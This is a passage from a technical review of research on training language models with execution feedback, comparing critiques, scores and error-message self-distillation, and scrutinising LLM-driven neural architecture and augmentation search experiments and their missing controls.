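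Only 57.8% of the first drafts were correct, a smaller share than for the version trained only to solve problems. The benefit came entirely from revision, so this experiment provides no evidence that learning to simulate programs improves the first program a model writes. The training may have contributed to the lower initial accuracy, since a model that can revise depends less on a correct first draft. The revision procedure alone doesn't explain the improvement, because when Maimon and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-32B without the special training, the share of solved problems fell by 10.6 points.

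### Critiques and scores from the same reviewer

Critiques are more directly comparable to scores than traces are, because a critique concerns one particular attempt, while traces teach a model about programs in general. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-nano both critique and score each answer. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, they trained a feedback-conditional policy on the critiques and a second policy on the scores with GRPO.

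A feedback-conditional policy learns to predict an answer from the request and the critique that the answer received. At test time, the user places a favorable critique before the request. If the training works perfectly, the probability of an answer *y* given a request *x* and a critique *c* is

*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ *p*₀(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*).

This is Bayes' rule with the critique as the evidence. Because the model learns which critiques go with bad answers, it can train on those answers without producing them by default. On a set of mathematics problems, the trained model scored 68.5% after a favorable critique and 17.1% after a scathing one.

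Neither scores nor critiques were clearly better. When training used one fixed set of answers, the base model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% with critiques and to 30.4% with filtered fine-tuning on correct answers. When training used fresh samples, accuracy was 38.7% with critiques and 38.4% with GRPO. That difference means little, since changing only the number of prompts per batch raised the result with critiques from 35.3% to 38.7%. On general reasoning, accuracy was 47.8% with critiques, 43.9% with GRPO, and 47.5% with GRPO after filtered fine-tuning.

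The comparison is less clean than the title suggests, because Luo and colleagues used correctness to choose the answers for the first stage and the reviewer's scores to find favorable critiques. They also ran no programs to obtain the feedback, so both the scores and the critiques were the reviewer's opinions. Later in training, the reviewer gave GRPO's answers higher scores than those of the critique-trained model, without a matching lead in accuracy. Measured test results and running times do not depend on a reviewer's opinion, so they cannot be inflated in this way, although they may still measure the wrong thing.

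Text can also teach a model things that nobody intended. Some favorable critiques praised an answer for being concise. When the model was trained on them, its answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, until Luo and colleagues removed the critiques that mentioned length.

Critiques did much better in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An 8-billion-parameter model attempted a task, read a critique and tried again. One training method taught the model to give the improved second answer on its first attempt, without the critique, and another taught it to predict the critique. On a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the first method reached 80.2% and the second 88.0%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO, which uses only scores. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the differences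 were small: GRPO reached 52.6%, the first method 54.8% and the second 56.7%.

The content of the critiques mattered, because the first method did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. But the critic had 235 billion parameters, almost 30 times as many as the learner, so its critiques could contain knowledge of how to solve the puzzles as well as information about the failed attempt. This control doesn't separate the effects of the two. A program's error message doesn't contain a stronger model's knowledge of how to solve the problem.

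### Feeding error messages back into the weights

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to use error messages without another model. The model writes a program, and the test environment returns a message with, for example, the type of error, the line and the input. The same model then processes its program again with this feedback *f* in the prompt. It doesn't write anything new at this point. For each position *t* in the program, the method compares the probabilities of the possible next tokens with and without the feedback:

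*A*ₜ = log [ *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *f*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) / *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) ].

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive *A*ₜ and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. GRPO instead uses the same value for every token in a program. In one example, the model wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was an instruction to exclude *n*. The comparison identified the few tokens that set the end of the range and left most of the others almost unchanged.

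Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The base model solved 27.9% of them, the GRPO version 41.2% and the self-distilled version 48.8%. Self-distillation reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs, and its extra processing took little time. This is one of the better-controlled comparisons because both methods used the same model and problems. However, the final evaluation used the same problems as training, which had access to half of their tests. The result therefore shows that the model learned these problems better, but not necessarily that it became better at programming in general.

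The error messages explain only part of the improvement. When one of the sampled programs passed the tests, the feedback also included that program as a solution. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with the test output alone, 42.6% with the passing programs alone and 48.3% with both. Error messages alone therefore did about as well as GRPO's scores, and the large gain required passing programs, which the method could identify only from the test results. In another check, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token-level values into one number per program. This version still beat GRPO, so the richer feedback helped even without separate values for each token.

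A disadvantage of the method is that the direction of each update depends on how the model interprets the feedback. A policy gradient points toward higher reward on average, but *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that existing self-distillation methods don't guarantee this. Because they evaluate one token at a time, they can also miss the delayed consequences of an early decision. The paper proposes a different objective, which provably leads to steady improvement, and reports strong results in coding, science and mathematics.

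A small experiment shows how easy it is to overestimate the value of textual feedback. For a Stanford course project, *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?*, Yao (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Yao had the model retry 800 failed attempts under different conditions. It succeeded 4.75% of the time with a message detailing the error, such as the value it had reached, 3.75% with a message from an unrelated attempt, and 6.88% with a fresh start and no feedback.

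Yao then fine-tuned the model on the successful tries from each condition and tested it without feedback. Training on the successes from fresh starts raised pass@1 from 8.6% to 16.8%, while training on those from the detailed messages raised it to 10.8%. The fresh starts still relied on execution feedback, because the scores determined which tries the model imitated. They also supplied more successes, 55 compared with 38. The model was tiny, and a message that an expression equals 40 and not 52 gives little indication of which operation to change.

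One likely reason for the poor result is that the feedback prompts included the failed attempt, which may have kept the model from trying something different. In Hübotter and colleagues' larger model, adding the failed program to the prompt alongside the feedback also lowered accuracy after training, from 48.3% to 44.5%.

### Where each has the advantage

Text feedback is most useful when every attempt fails. GRPO then has no differences in score to learn from, while each error message can still suggest a change. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine contest problems for which 64 samples from the base model had less than a 3% chance of containing a solution. Training on the feedback from each failure led to a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. The researchers had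 excluded problems that no method solved, so the selection was favorable.

Text feedback has also worked better than scores on logic puzzles and in creative writing. On one writing benchmark judged by a language model, Song and colleagues measured 8.80 out of 10 for training on improved second answers and 6.83 for GRPO. Traces have clearly helped models predict what a program will output.

Training on scores has worked better for weak models, which are bad at interpreting feedback. Hübotter and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding GRPO's advantages to self-distillation helped another small model but slightly hurt larger ones. They also compared the two methods on science questions where the only feedback was right or wrong, so self-distillation had to use the model's own correct answers as text. After five hours of training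 on the same hardware, Qwen3-8B reached 80.9% in chemistry with self-distillation and 74.5% with GRPO, but in biology GRPO led 59.9% to 56.8%.

None of these comparisons involved designing neural networks. In that task, error messages can help with programs that crash, but a network that trains without errors and still classifies poorly produces no error message. It can still be scored, even when nobody can explain the result.

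## What happened when a model was trained on the neural networks it had designed?

Khalid and colleagues trained a language model using the measured accuracy of neural networks it had designed. Their experiment is the main evidence for the claim that models "internalize" measured results. Over 22 cycles, the networks' mean accuracy after one epoch of training rose from 28% to about 50%. However, runs with parts of the method removed suggest that selecting networks by accuracy accounts for the smaller part of this rise.

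### Where the seed data came from

The loop starts from LEMUR, a public collection of neural networks. Each entry contains a network's code, written with the Python library PyTorch, and its measured performance. According to *LEMUR Neural Network Dataset* (2025), the collection is mainly for fine-tuning language models that automate machine learning.

Kochnev and colleagues built NNGPT, the software framework behind the experiment, around the LEMUR collection. A language model writes a network and its training settings, the framework checks and trains the network, and the code and results are added to LEMUR. Other parts of NNGPT use these records to recommend training settings, predict final accuracy, find reusable pieces of code or train the language model further. The framework has trained over 10,000 networks, more than 5,000 of which came from this loop. LEMUR therefore contains networks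 written by language models as well as by people, and the seed data that Khalid and colleagues took from it may also contain both.

NNGPT's reinforcement learning component gave mixed results. On SVHN, 14 generated networks had an average accuracy of 81% after one epoch. On CIFAR-100, five networks averaged 1.6%, compared with 1% for guessing. Kochnev and colleagues treat these results as diagnostic because the samples were small. Khalid and colleagues used the same framework but chose filtered fine-tuning, a simpler method.

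Khalid and colleagues began with 109,913 LEMUR records, most of which were slight variants of one another. Removing near-duplicates left 1,065 records, and 849 of these fitted the required format. They turned each one into two training examples with identical code, one with a request for a CIFAR-10 network and the other with a request for a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The seed data therefore had 1,698 examples but only 849 different networks.

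### The training loop

The language model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct-v1.5. In every cycle it received the same prompt, which asked for a CIFAR-10 network with at most 500,000 parameters that would reach a high accuracy in its first epoch. Khalid and colleagues then processed the programs as follows:

1. They discarded programs that Python could not parse, that did not produce a network, or that crashed on a dummy input.
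2. They trained each remaining network for one epoch with fixed settings and measured its accuracy on validation images, which are images kept out of training.
3. They kept a network if its accuracy exceeded 40% and its code was not a near-duplicate of any program in the training set or any earlier program from the same cycle.
4. They added these networks to the training set and fine-tuned the model on the whole set for five epochs, using LoRA.

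The seed examples stayed in the training set throughout. By the end, the set had grown to 2,153 examples, of which 455 were networks the model had designed and the other 79% were seed examples.

The model wrote 50 programs in the first cycle. From the eleventh cycle on, the researchers adjusted the number to find at least 30 acceptable networks per cycle. They estimate the whole run took between 90 and 266 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

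### Results on CIFAR-10

The table below shows six of the 22 cycles. "Valid" programs are those that ran and trained. The last column gives the share of all the model's programs that produced a network above the 40% threshold. For cycle 1, this is one network out of 50 programs. For the other cycles, it is the valid rate multiplied by the share of valid networks above the threshold.

| Cycle | Training examples | Valid programs | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy | Valid networks above 40% | All programs above 40% |
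|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,698 | 44.0% | 28.1% | 47.8% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 5 | 1,724 | 32.0% | 29.9% | 49.1% | 6.8% | 2% |
| 10 | 1,785 | 53.8% | 37.7% | 55.5% | 38.0% | 20% |
| 15 | 1,911 | 66.8% | 47.4% | 58.6% | 80.7% | 54% |
| 18 | 2,025 | 59.1% | 51.0% | 64.0% | 96.8% | 57% |
| 22 | 2,153 | 41.8% | 49.5% | 57.6% | 92.9% | 39% |

By cycle 18, the average network was more accurate than the best one from cycle 1. The prompt and sampling settings stayed the same, so this is good evidence for the weakest reading of "internalize", which is that the model's output shifted toward programs that score well.

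The model did not become much more reliable at writing programs that run. The valid rate fell at first, peaked at 74.5% in cycle 14, and dropped sharply in the final cycle to slightly below where it had started. Its average over all cycles was 50.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.0% to 56.1%. This overlaps the first cycle's interval of 31.2% to 57.7%, so the data do not establish an overall improvement. Khalid and colleagues suggest that the final drop occurred because the model lost syntactic variety as it specialized in accurate networks. The drop could also be an unlucky sample, and only further cycles could have shown which explanation is right.

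The share of above-threshold networks in cycle 1 is also uncertain. The cycle table gives 2.04%, while the ablation table gives 4.55% for what appears to be the same set of networks. A valid rate of 44.0% means that 22 of the 50 programs worked. One network out of 22 is 4.55%, and one out of 49 is 2.04%, so the larger figure is probably right. Either way, the share comes from a single network. This hardly matters when the final share is above 90%, but it makes statements such as "a 47-fold increase" meaningless.

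Khalid and colleagues report that simple hand-designed networks usually reach 35–45% accuracy under the same training conditions. The model's first networks were thus worse on average than a standard three-layer design, and its late ones were somewhat better. However, one of the generated networks they present in detail has a single convolutional block and reached 58.1%. Such a small network would probably not beat ordinary three-layer ones by more than 13 points, so the range for hand-designed networks may be too low.

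Some of the improvement may also come from larger networks. The prompt set a limit of 500,000 parameters, but the acceptance checks did not check for it. The most accurate network presented in detail, at 62.8% accuracy, widens from 256 to 512 channels in its last stage. With the usual 3 × 3 filters, that step alone requires 256 × 512 × 9 weights, or about 1.2 million. Learning to exceed the limit would raise accuracy, but it would not help a user who needed a small network.

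### CIFAR-100 and SVHN

Khalid and colleagues repeated all 22 cycles on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, changing only the task description in the prompt and the accuracy threshold. They set the threshold at 20% for CIFAR-100, which has many more classes, and at 70% for SVHN, where networks learn quickly. On both datasets, they report that the model again produced more valid programs, its networks shifted toward higher accuracy, and it kept producing networks that passed the similarity filter.

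The CIFAR-10 result is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset, because it was repeated on others. Each run had its own training set, scores and series of models, so the runs do not test whether a preference learned on one dataset helps on another, although the abstract calls the repetition "cross-dataset transfer".

### What the ablations separate

Khalid and colleagues ran three ablations, each with one component of the method removed: the similarity filter, the accuracy threshold, or the repeated training on new networks. In the last ablation, they fine-tuned the model once on the seed data and then sampled networks from it without further training. The figures for the full method and the other two ablations pool the networks from all cycles.

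| Version | Valid programs | Mean accuracy | Valid networks above 40% | Distinct networks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.6% | 42.3% | 51.1% | 455 |
| No similarity filter | 52.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 220 |
| No accuracy threshold | 51.0% | 38.5% | 34.0% | 470 |
| No repeated training | 44.0% | 28.1% | 4.55% | 1 |

The full method's mean accuracy is 14.2 points higher than that of the model trained only once. Without the accuracy threshold, networks enter the training set regardless of their accuracy, and the difference is still 10.4 points, almost three quarters of the improvement. The share of networks above 40% accuracy is 47 points higher with the full method and 29 points higher without the threshold, so a little under two thirds of that improvement remains.

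The accuracy threshold had an effect, since the confidence intervals for the two means (41.8–42.8% with the threshold and 37.8–39.3% without it) do not overlap. The difference may have been larger late in the runs than in the pooled figures. In the full run, the mean was 42.3% across all cycles, but the late cycles reached about 50%. Khalid and colleagues report that without the threshold, the share of above-threshold networks rose more slowly and leveled off at a lower value. Comparing the final models would therefore be more informative than comparing pooled averages.

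The version without repeated training is a weak baseline. Its valid rate, mean accuracy and number of accepted networks are identical to those of cycle 1, which suggests that it is the same 50 programs rather than a separate run. Khalid and colleagues also report a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 50.2% for its mean accuracy. Taken literally, this interval would make the comparison useless, because it includes the results of all the other versions.

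However, the published interval of 22 points either side must be wrong if it refers to the mean of 22 accuracies. Every network in cycle 1 scored between 0% and 47.8%, so even with the widest spread possible given their mean, the interval would extend only about 11 points each way. The published interval may instead describe the spread of individual networks. In that case, their standard deviation was about 11 points and the uncertainty of the mean was about 5 points each way, so the rise in accuracy is much larger than the uncertainty.

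The ablation isolates the contribution of the accuracy score, which is the part of the execution feedback that the word "empirical" refers to. The score accounts for a quarter of the improvement, but execution feedback as a whole may account for more, because even without the threshold, a program had to run and complete an epoch of training before the model could learn from it. The ablation doesn't explain why accuracy rose by 10 points when programs weren't selected for it.

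### The missing controls

One possible explanation is additional training on the seed data, since each cycle included five more passes through these 1,698 examples. Khalid and colleagues do not specify whether each cycle continued from the previous cycle's LoRA weights or restarted from the original DeepSeek-Coder, which affects how to interpret the results.

If the weights carried over between cycles, the model had gone through the seed data about 110 times by the end. Its networks could then have improved because it was learning to imitate the seed networks more closely, regardless of the examples it had added. If each cycle started again from the original weights, the number of passes stayed at five, and only the added examples can explain the improvement. By cycle 10, these made up at most 87 of 1,785 examples (5%), but mean accuracy had already risen by almost 10 points. It would be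 remarkable for such a small addition to have this effect, though it could have, since the added examples answered exactly the kind of request the model would see again.

The researchers could settle this question by running the same 22 cycles of fine-tuning on the seed data alone and sampling from the model after each one. The version without repeated training does not provide this control because it stops after the first round.

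Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) came close to such a control in *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search*, while studying something else. Their models wrote edits of about 30 to 50 lines to existing networks instead of complete programs of 200 lines or more. Successful networks joined the pool available for editing, but the models were fine-tuned on the same LEMUR examples in all 22 cycles. The share of usable edits increased over the cycles while accuracy stayed roughly stable, and Adhikari and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure to the seed examples.

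This result is some evidence that more seed training alone does not raise accuracy. But an edited network's accuracy depends heavily on the network it started from, so accuracy had less room to change than when the model writes the whole network. DeepSeek-Coder was trained on none of its own successes, yet its best edited network reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10 after one epoch, compared with 64.0% for the complete networks of Khalid and colleagues. The quality of the starting networks and their training settings probably explain most of that gap.

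The study also lacks a random-selection control. In each cycle, such a control would add the same number of networks as the full method, but choose them at random from those that had trained successfully. This would show how much the scores contributed when the amount and timing of the new data were equal. The version without the accuracy threshold resembles this control and added a similar total, 470 networks compared with 455. But the timing must have been very different, because only one network qualified in the first cycle of the full run, while most of the 22 valid ones could have qualified without a threshold.

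The best accuracy in each cycle is of little help in judging whether training improved the model, because a search can raise it without changing the model. Gu, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) showed this in *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory*, using a slightly smaller DeepSeek-Coder with frozen weights. At each step, the model received the code of the best network so far and suggestions based on the last five attempts and their results. Over 2,000 attempts on CIFAR-10, the best one-epoch accuracy rose from 28.2% to 69.2%.

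Gu and colleagues reached 69.2% by searching with a frozen model, so a rising best score is not evidence of learning in the weights. Their result does not prove that this kind of search is better than fine-tuning, because they used different training settings. When they removed the record of past attempts, the search stagnated, although it still happened upon one network with about 66% accuracy.

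### How new were the networks?

The title of the study, *From Memorization to Creativity*, suggests that the model moved beyond what it had seen. The evidence for this is that 455 networks passed the similarity filter before entering the training set.

The filter divides a program into tokens and collects every sequence of ten consecutive tokens. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences from two programs, their similarity is

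*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Khalid and colleagues rejected a program if its estimated similarity to any program in the comparison set was above 0.9.

A program can pass this test with few changes. Replacing one token alters the ten sequences that contain it. If a program has *N* different sequences and *k* widely spaced tokens change, then

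*J* = (*N* − 10*k*) / (*N* + 10*k*),

which falls below 0.9 as soon as *k* exceeds *N*/190. In a program with 1,000 sequences, six changes are enough. The tokens include names and numbers, so renaming a variable that occurs in six places could make a network count as novel, even though it would compute exactly the same thing. Khalid and colleagues mention this problem among their limitations. The filter works on text, so different code for equivalent networks can pass.

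The filter was still useful because it kept the training data varied, though variety is a more modest achievement than novelty. Without the filter, the model added fewer than half as many distinct programs to the training set, and accuracy was almost the same.

A second problem is that the filter checks a new program only against the seed data and the model's earlier output, not against the 2 trillion tokens DeepSeek-Coder was pretrained on. A network that the model had memorized from a public repository would pass if LEMUR had no close copy of it.

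Khalid and colleagues consider one of the generated networks particularly notable because it contains residual blocks, which have shortcuts around some of their layers. They describe this as an "emergence of residual connections" and suggest that the model re-derived the pattern through the feedback loop instead of copying it.

The details of the network suggest that the model copied existing designs. Residual blocks come from ResNet, a well-known family of image networks, and PyTorch's standard image library has long included an implementation. In both that implementation and the generated network, the block adds a variable called "identity" to one called "out" and uses a separate branch when the dimensions change. The generated network has stages of 3, 4 and 6 blocks, the same as the first three stages of ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Its final part, with a layer of 4,096 units and dropout,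 resembles the older AlexNet. The model did not need its pretraining to copy residual blocks, because the seed data already included residual networks, according to the same supplement.

A familiar block with its usual variable names is not evidence that a model discovered the block from accuracy scores. The whole network may still be new, and combining known parts in a new way can be valuable.

Khalid and colleagues anticipated the objection that pretraining might confine the model to familiar designs. They argue that DeepSeek-Coder was trained on general code, of which network designs are only a small and varied fraction, so its strongest tendency should be toward valid PyTorch code rather than any particular family of networks. But even a very small fraction of 2 trillion tokens can contain a great many copies of a popular design.

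They also argue that the 455 networks differ from all 109,913 original LEMUR records, which would give a lower bound on how far the model moved from its prior. The filter does not guarantee this difference. The researchers had reduced the records to one representative of each group of near-duplicates, so a new program can be just different enough from the representative to pass while closely matching another member of the group. Even if the networks did differ from every record, LEMUR is the seed data and not the model's prior, so the difference does not show how far the networks are from the pretraining data.

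The researchers' last argument that the loop widened the range of designs is that the number of accepted networks rose from 1 in the first cycle to 40 in the seventeenth. This increase reflects higher accuracy and more sampling, and it could have occurred while the variety of designs stayed the same or shrank. A network had to pass the accuracy threshold as well as the similarity filter, and in the first cycle the threshold alone excluded all but one network, however original the others were. From the eleventh cycle on, the researchers also kept sampling until they had at least 30 acceptable networks.

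A stronger test would search public code for close matches to the accepted networks. It would also compare the networks' computation graphs, which show their operations and how they connect, so that renaming variables would no longer affect the result.

Khalid and colleagues do not claim to have built a competitive search method or to have found networks that beat hand-designed ones after full training. They chose one-epoch accuracy because it takes little compute to measure, and they acknowledge that it may favor networks that learn fast and then stop improving. The revised abstract is also more cautious. It says the model internalizes "empirical architectural priors" instead of "non-textual rewards", and it links the new phrase to a measurable shift in what the model writes, which is the part of the claim that the experiment supports.

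### Unusual layer widths

A model that had really learned from measurements should sometimes depart from what people usually write. Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) report such a case in *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models*. They studied layer width, which is the number of channels (separate feature maps) that each layer passes on. Engineers tend to choose powers of two, such as 64 or 128, partly because these suit the hardware.

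Uzun and colleagues fine-tuned a different 7-billion-parameter model, OlympicCoder-7B, on pairs of networks. The model received one network, its measured accuracy and a higher target accuracy, and learned to write the other network, which had reached the target. In each round, the model then proposed changes to networks from the database. The researchers trained the changed networks on CIFAR-100 for one epoch, stored the results and fine-tuned the model again.

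Only 20 of the 220 programs that the model wrote were valid. The best of these reached 31.1% accuracy, compared with 25.0% for the best network from the initial phase. In the valid networks, 40.9% of the layer widths were not powers of two. Accuracy tended to be higher when the second layer was narrower (a correlation of −0.47) and the fourth layer was wider (+0.53). The best network had widths of 64, 99, 256 and 1,536. Uzun and colleagues concluded that the model had acquired architectural priors specific to the task.

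The seed data may explain the unusual widths more simply. To get enough examples, the researchers had written a program that changed the widths of AlexNet's layers and adjusted the neighboring layers to fit. It produced 1,129 variants, with new widths chosen from the range 4 to 1,025. Only nine of the 1,022 whole numbers in this range are powers of two, so if the program chose evenly from the range, more than 99% of the new widths were non-standard.

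The model did not have to learn from accuracy scores that a layer can have 99 channels, because its first training examples contained many such numbers. If anything, it used standard widths more often than the automatic edits did. It could even have learned from the unedited network that widths need not be powers of two, since two of the five convolutional layers in PyTorch's usual version of AlexNet have 192 and 384 channels.

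The width of 1,536, however, lies outside the range of the edits, so the model must have taken it from somewhere else or extrapolated. The last stage of ConvNeXt-Large, a well-known image network, has the same width, so the number is not unusual. Networks also usually get wider toward the end. A common pattern is 64, 128, 256 and 512, and the best network differs from it in two places.

Random edits explain the preference for narrow second layers and wide fourth layers less easily, since such edits favor no particular layer. But the sample is small. If the calculation included all 20 valid networks, correlations of −0.47 and +0.53 would arise by chance about 4% and 2% of the time, respectively. With at least four layers to examine, one or two such values are not very surprising. The correlations also describe which generated networks did well, not what the model had learned. To show learning,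 the model would have to write such networks more often in late rounds than in early ones.

The increase in accuracy over time is also hard to interpret. Uzun and colleagues found that four valid networks from late rounds were on average 4.7 percentage points more accurate than nine from early rounds. They calculate a 0.8% probability that a difference this large would occur by chance, but advise caution because there were so few late networks.

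Even a real difference might not come from the model's weights. The prompt contained an existing network from the database, and the database kept growing during the search. Better starting networks could improve the results even if the model stayed the same. Khalid and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their prompt fixed.

A change of design also weakens the comparison with the initial phase. The automatic edits produced variants of AlexNet, but the later networks used a different design, AirNet. If the initial best of 25.0% came from an AlexNet variant, as the description suggests, some of the improvement may come from the new design rather than from better widths.

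The natural control would be to apply the same automatic edits to AirNet, train 20 of the resulting networks and compare them with the model's 20. Uzun and colleagues state in their conclusion that they have not shown their method to be better than random search, although their abstract says that the learned priors distinguish it from random search. A random search would also waste fewer attempts, because the editing program automatically repairs the neighboring layers, whereas 200 of the model's 220 programs failed.

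## Did the models learn what works, or only what scores well after one epoch?

The neural network experiments scored each network after one epoch, but image classifiers meant for actual use are trained for much longer. A model could therefore learn design choices that raise first-epoch scores but don't help fully trained networks, or even harm them.

Some evidence supports using one-epoch scores. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) compared methods for abandoning unpromising training runs early, and found that dropping candidates after one epoch worked so well that more elaborate methods added little or nothing. Khalid and colleagues cite this result to justify their one-epoch scores. However, it concerns fully connected networks, which are simpler than the convolutional networks in their study. Early discarding also requires less of a score than fine-tuning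 does. The score only has to identify poor candidates, because the search trains the rest for longer, whereas the fine-tuning loops never use results from longer training.

A one-epoch score is a less reliable test of data augmentation, which means changing the training images at random, for example by cropping or recoloring them. The main purpose of augmentation is to stop a network from memorizing images that it is trained on repeatedly. During the first epoch every image is new, so there is little memorization to prevent, and the altered images are harder to learn from. A one-epoch score should therefore favor functions that change the images very little. *RandAugment* (2019) reported a related problem. The best augmentation strength increased with training set size and also depended on network size, so a search on a small proxy task could pick the wrong strength.

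### The case of Resize(256)

The model that Shrestha and colleagues trained in January 2026 wrote functions of this kind. The functions' mean accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, but the upward trend is uncertain. Across the 28 rounds, the correlation between round number and mean accuracy was 0.34, and a correlation at least that strong would occur about 8% of the time if there were no trend. The means also leave out functions that failed to run.

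A model that copied image sizes from its seed examples as often as they occurred, without regard to accuracy, would write Resize(256) about one time in three. The researchers had set 1,180 of the 3,541 seed examples by hand to use this setting, which enlarges images to 256 pixels. The other 2,361 were the automatically generated functions that remained after the researchers removed duplicates, and all of them resized images to 64 pixels.

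How often the model chose 256 pixels could still be evidence that it learned from the scores. The model always imitated the better function of a pair, so if 256 pixels really improved accuracy, that size would appear in more than a third of the functions it imitated. If the model's own functions showed a matching rise, and the rise disappeared when the researchers shuffled the accuracies among the functions, that would show that the scores mattered. Shrestha and colleagues instead point to the variety of sizes that the model wrote, such as 224, 256 and 32. But 224 is the usual input size for well-known image networks and 32 is the original size of the CIFAR-10 images, so the model could have learned both from public code.

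Enlarging the images may well be useful, whether or not the code-generating model learned to do it from the scores. Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, trained the network ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images of different sizes. It reached 84.64% accuracy at 32 pixels, 92.79% at 224 and 86.77% at 1,024. Enlarging an image adds no information, but it makes the objects larger relative to the area that each layer processes. This changes how many layers contribute to the answer, so the best image size depends on the network.

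### Retraining for 20 epochs

*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov, November 2026), a second study by the same team, tested whether the advantage lasts. The researchers fine-tuned OlympicCoder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Each base model wrote ten functions per dataset, and each fine-tuned model wrote 270 over 27 cycles. The researchers scored every function by training a ResNet-18 with it for one epoch. They then took the ten highest-scoring functions from each source and trained a new network with each for 20 epochs.

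The table shows the accuracy of the best function before and after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Model | Best after one epoch | Best after 20 epochs | Change at 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | OlympicCoder | 82.7% → 89.4% | 94.2% → 95.4% | +1.3 points |
| SVHN | Qwen | 73.1% → 90.6% | 93.6% → 95.9% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | OlympicCoder | 47.1% → 59.0% | 87.3% → 86.3% | −1.0 point |
| CIFAR-10 | Qwen | 51.4% → 59.7% | 81.4% → 88.8% | +7.4 points |
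| CIFAR-100 | OlympicCoder | 16.3% → 24.5% | 54.4% → 48.7% | −5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Qwen | 16.5% → 24.6% | 58.3% → 49.1% | −9.1 points |

Fine-tuning raised the best one-epoch score in all six cases but the 20-epoch result in only three. The best CIFAR-100 function in the whole study was one of the ten that the base version of Qwen had written. The average results of the retrained functions were similarly mixed, improving for both models on SVHN, one on CIFAR-10 and neither on CIFAR-100.

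The six one-epoch gains are hard to interpret, because the best of 270 functions will usually beat the best of ten even if the model has not changed. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected difference is about 1.3 standard deviations. The study's automatically generated CIFAR-10 functions had standard deviations of roughly 5 to 9 points. If the language models' functions varied as much, the extra attempts could add 7 to 11 points, close to the gains of 12.0 and 8.3 points on that dataset. The extra attempts probably added less, since one-epoch accuracy seems to have a ceiling at a little over 60%. Comparing average scores for the same number of functions from each model would avoid the problem.

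Choosing augmentation methods by their results after one epoch can reject methods that do better with longer training. In the same study, TrivialAugment, a standard method that applies one random change to each image, reached 46.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one epoch, compared with 58.3% without augmentation. After 20 epochs, it reached 80.4%, compared with 76.6% without augmentation.

### How well one epoch predicts twenty

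Shrestha and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the retrained functions' one-epoch scores and their 20-epoch accuracies. The correlation is 1 if the functions rank in the same order on both measures, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Dataset | Network | Functions | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 41 | 0.756 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
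| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 43 | 0.470 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 42 | 0.024 | −0.28 to 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 43 | −0.024 | −0.32 to 0.28 |

With ResNet-18, the one-epoch score was a good guide on SVHN but apparently no guide on the other two datasets. The intervals for those two include a weak relationship, but not a strong one.

One possible objection is that Shrestha and colleagues had retrained only functions with high scores, and even a good measure cannot correctly rank functions whose scores are all similar. They therefore ran a positive control, a test that should show a real relationship if the method can detect one. They scored all 6,000 automatically generated CIFAR-10 functions after one epoch with two networks, ResNet-18 and the more compact MobileNetV2. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.853. When the researchers kept only functions with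 scores in the same range as those of the retrained functions, from 35.0% to 61.2%, the correlation was still 0.816.

The control is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The restricted range still contained 5,548 of the 6,000 functions, whereas the 43 retrained functions were concentrated near the top. Two one-epoch scores are also more likely to agree than a one-epoch score and a 20-epoch score. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge both limits. A stricter control would compare the two networks on a few dozen functions with scores distributed like those of the retrained ones.

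In the control, two separately trained networks agreed too well across the collection for one-epoch accuracy to be mostly luck. They also agreed after 20 epochs, with a correlation of 0.855 on the retrained functions. Both measurements are therefore fairly repeatable, so the low correlation between them on CIFAR-10 probably means that they measure different things. If so, averaging many one-epoch measurements would not make them a better guide to 20-epoch accuracy.

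Scores after longer training might show what works. On the three datasets, the ranking ten epochs into a run correlated with the final ranking at between 0.835 and 0.918. These correlations are somewhat inflated because both rankings come from the same runs, with the same starting weights and the same order of images.

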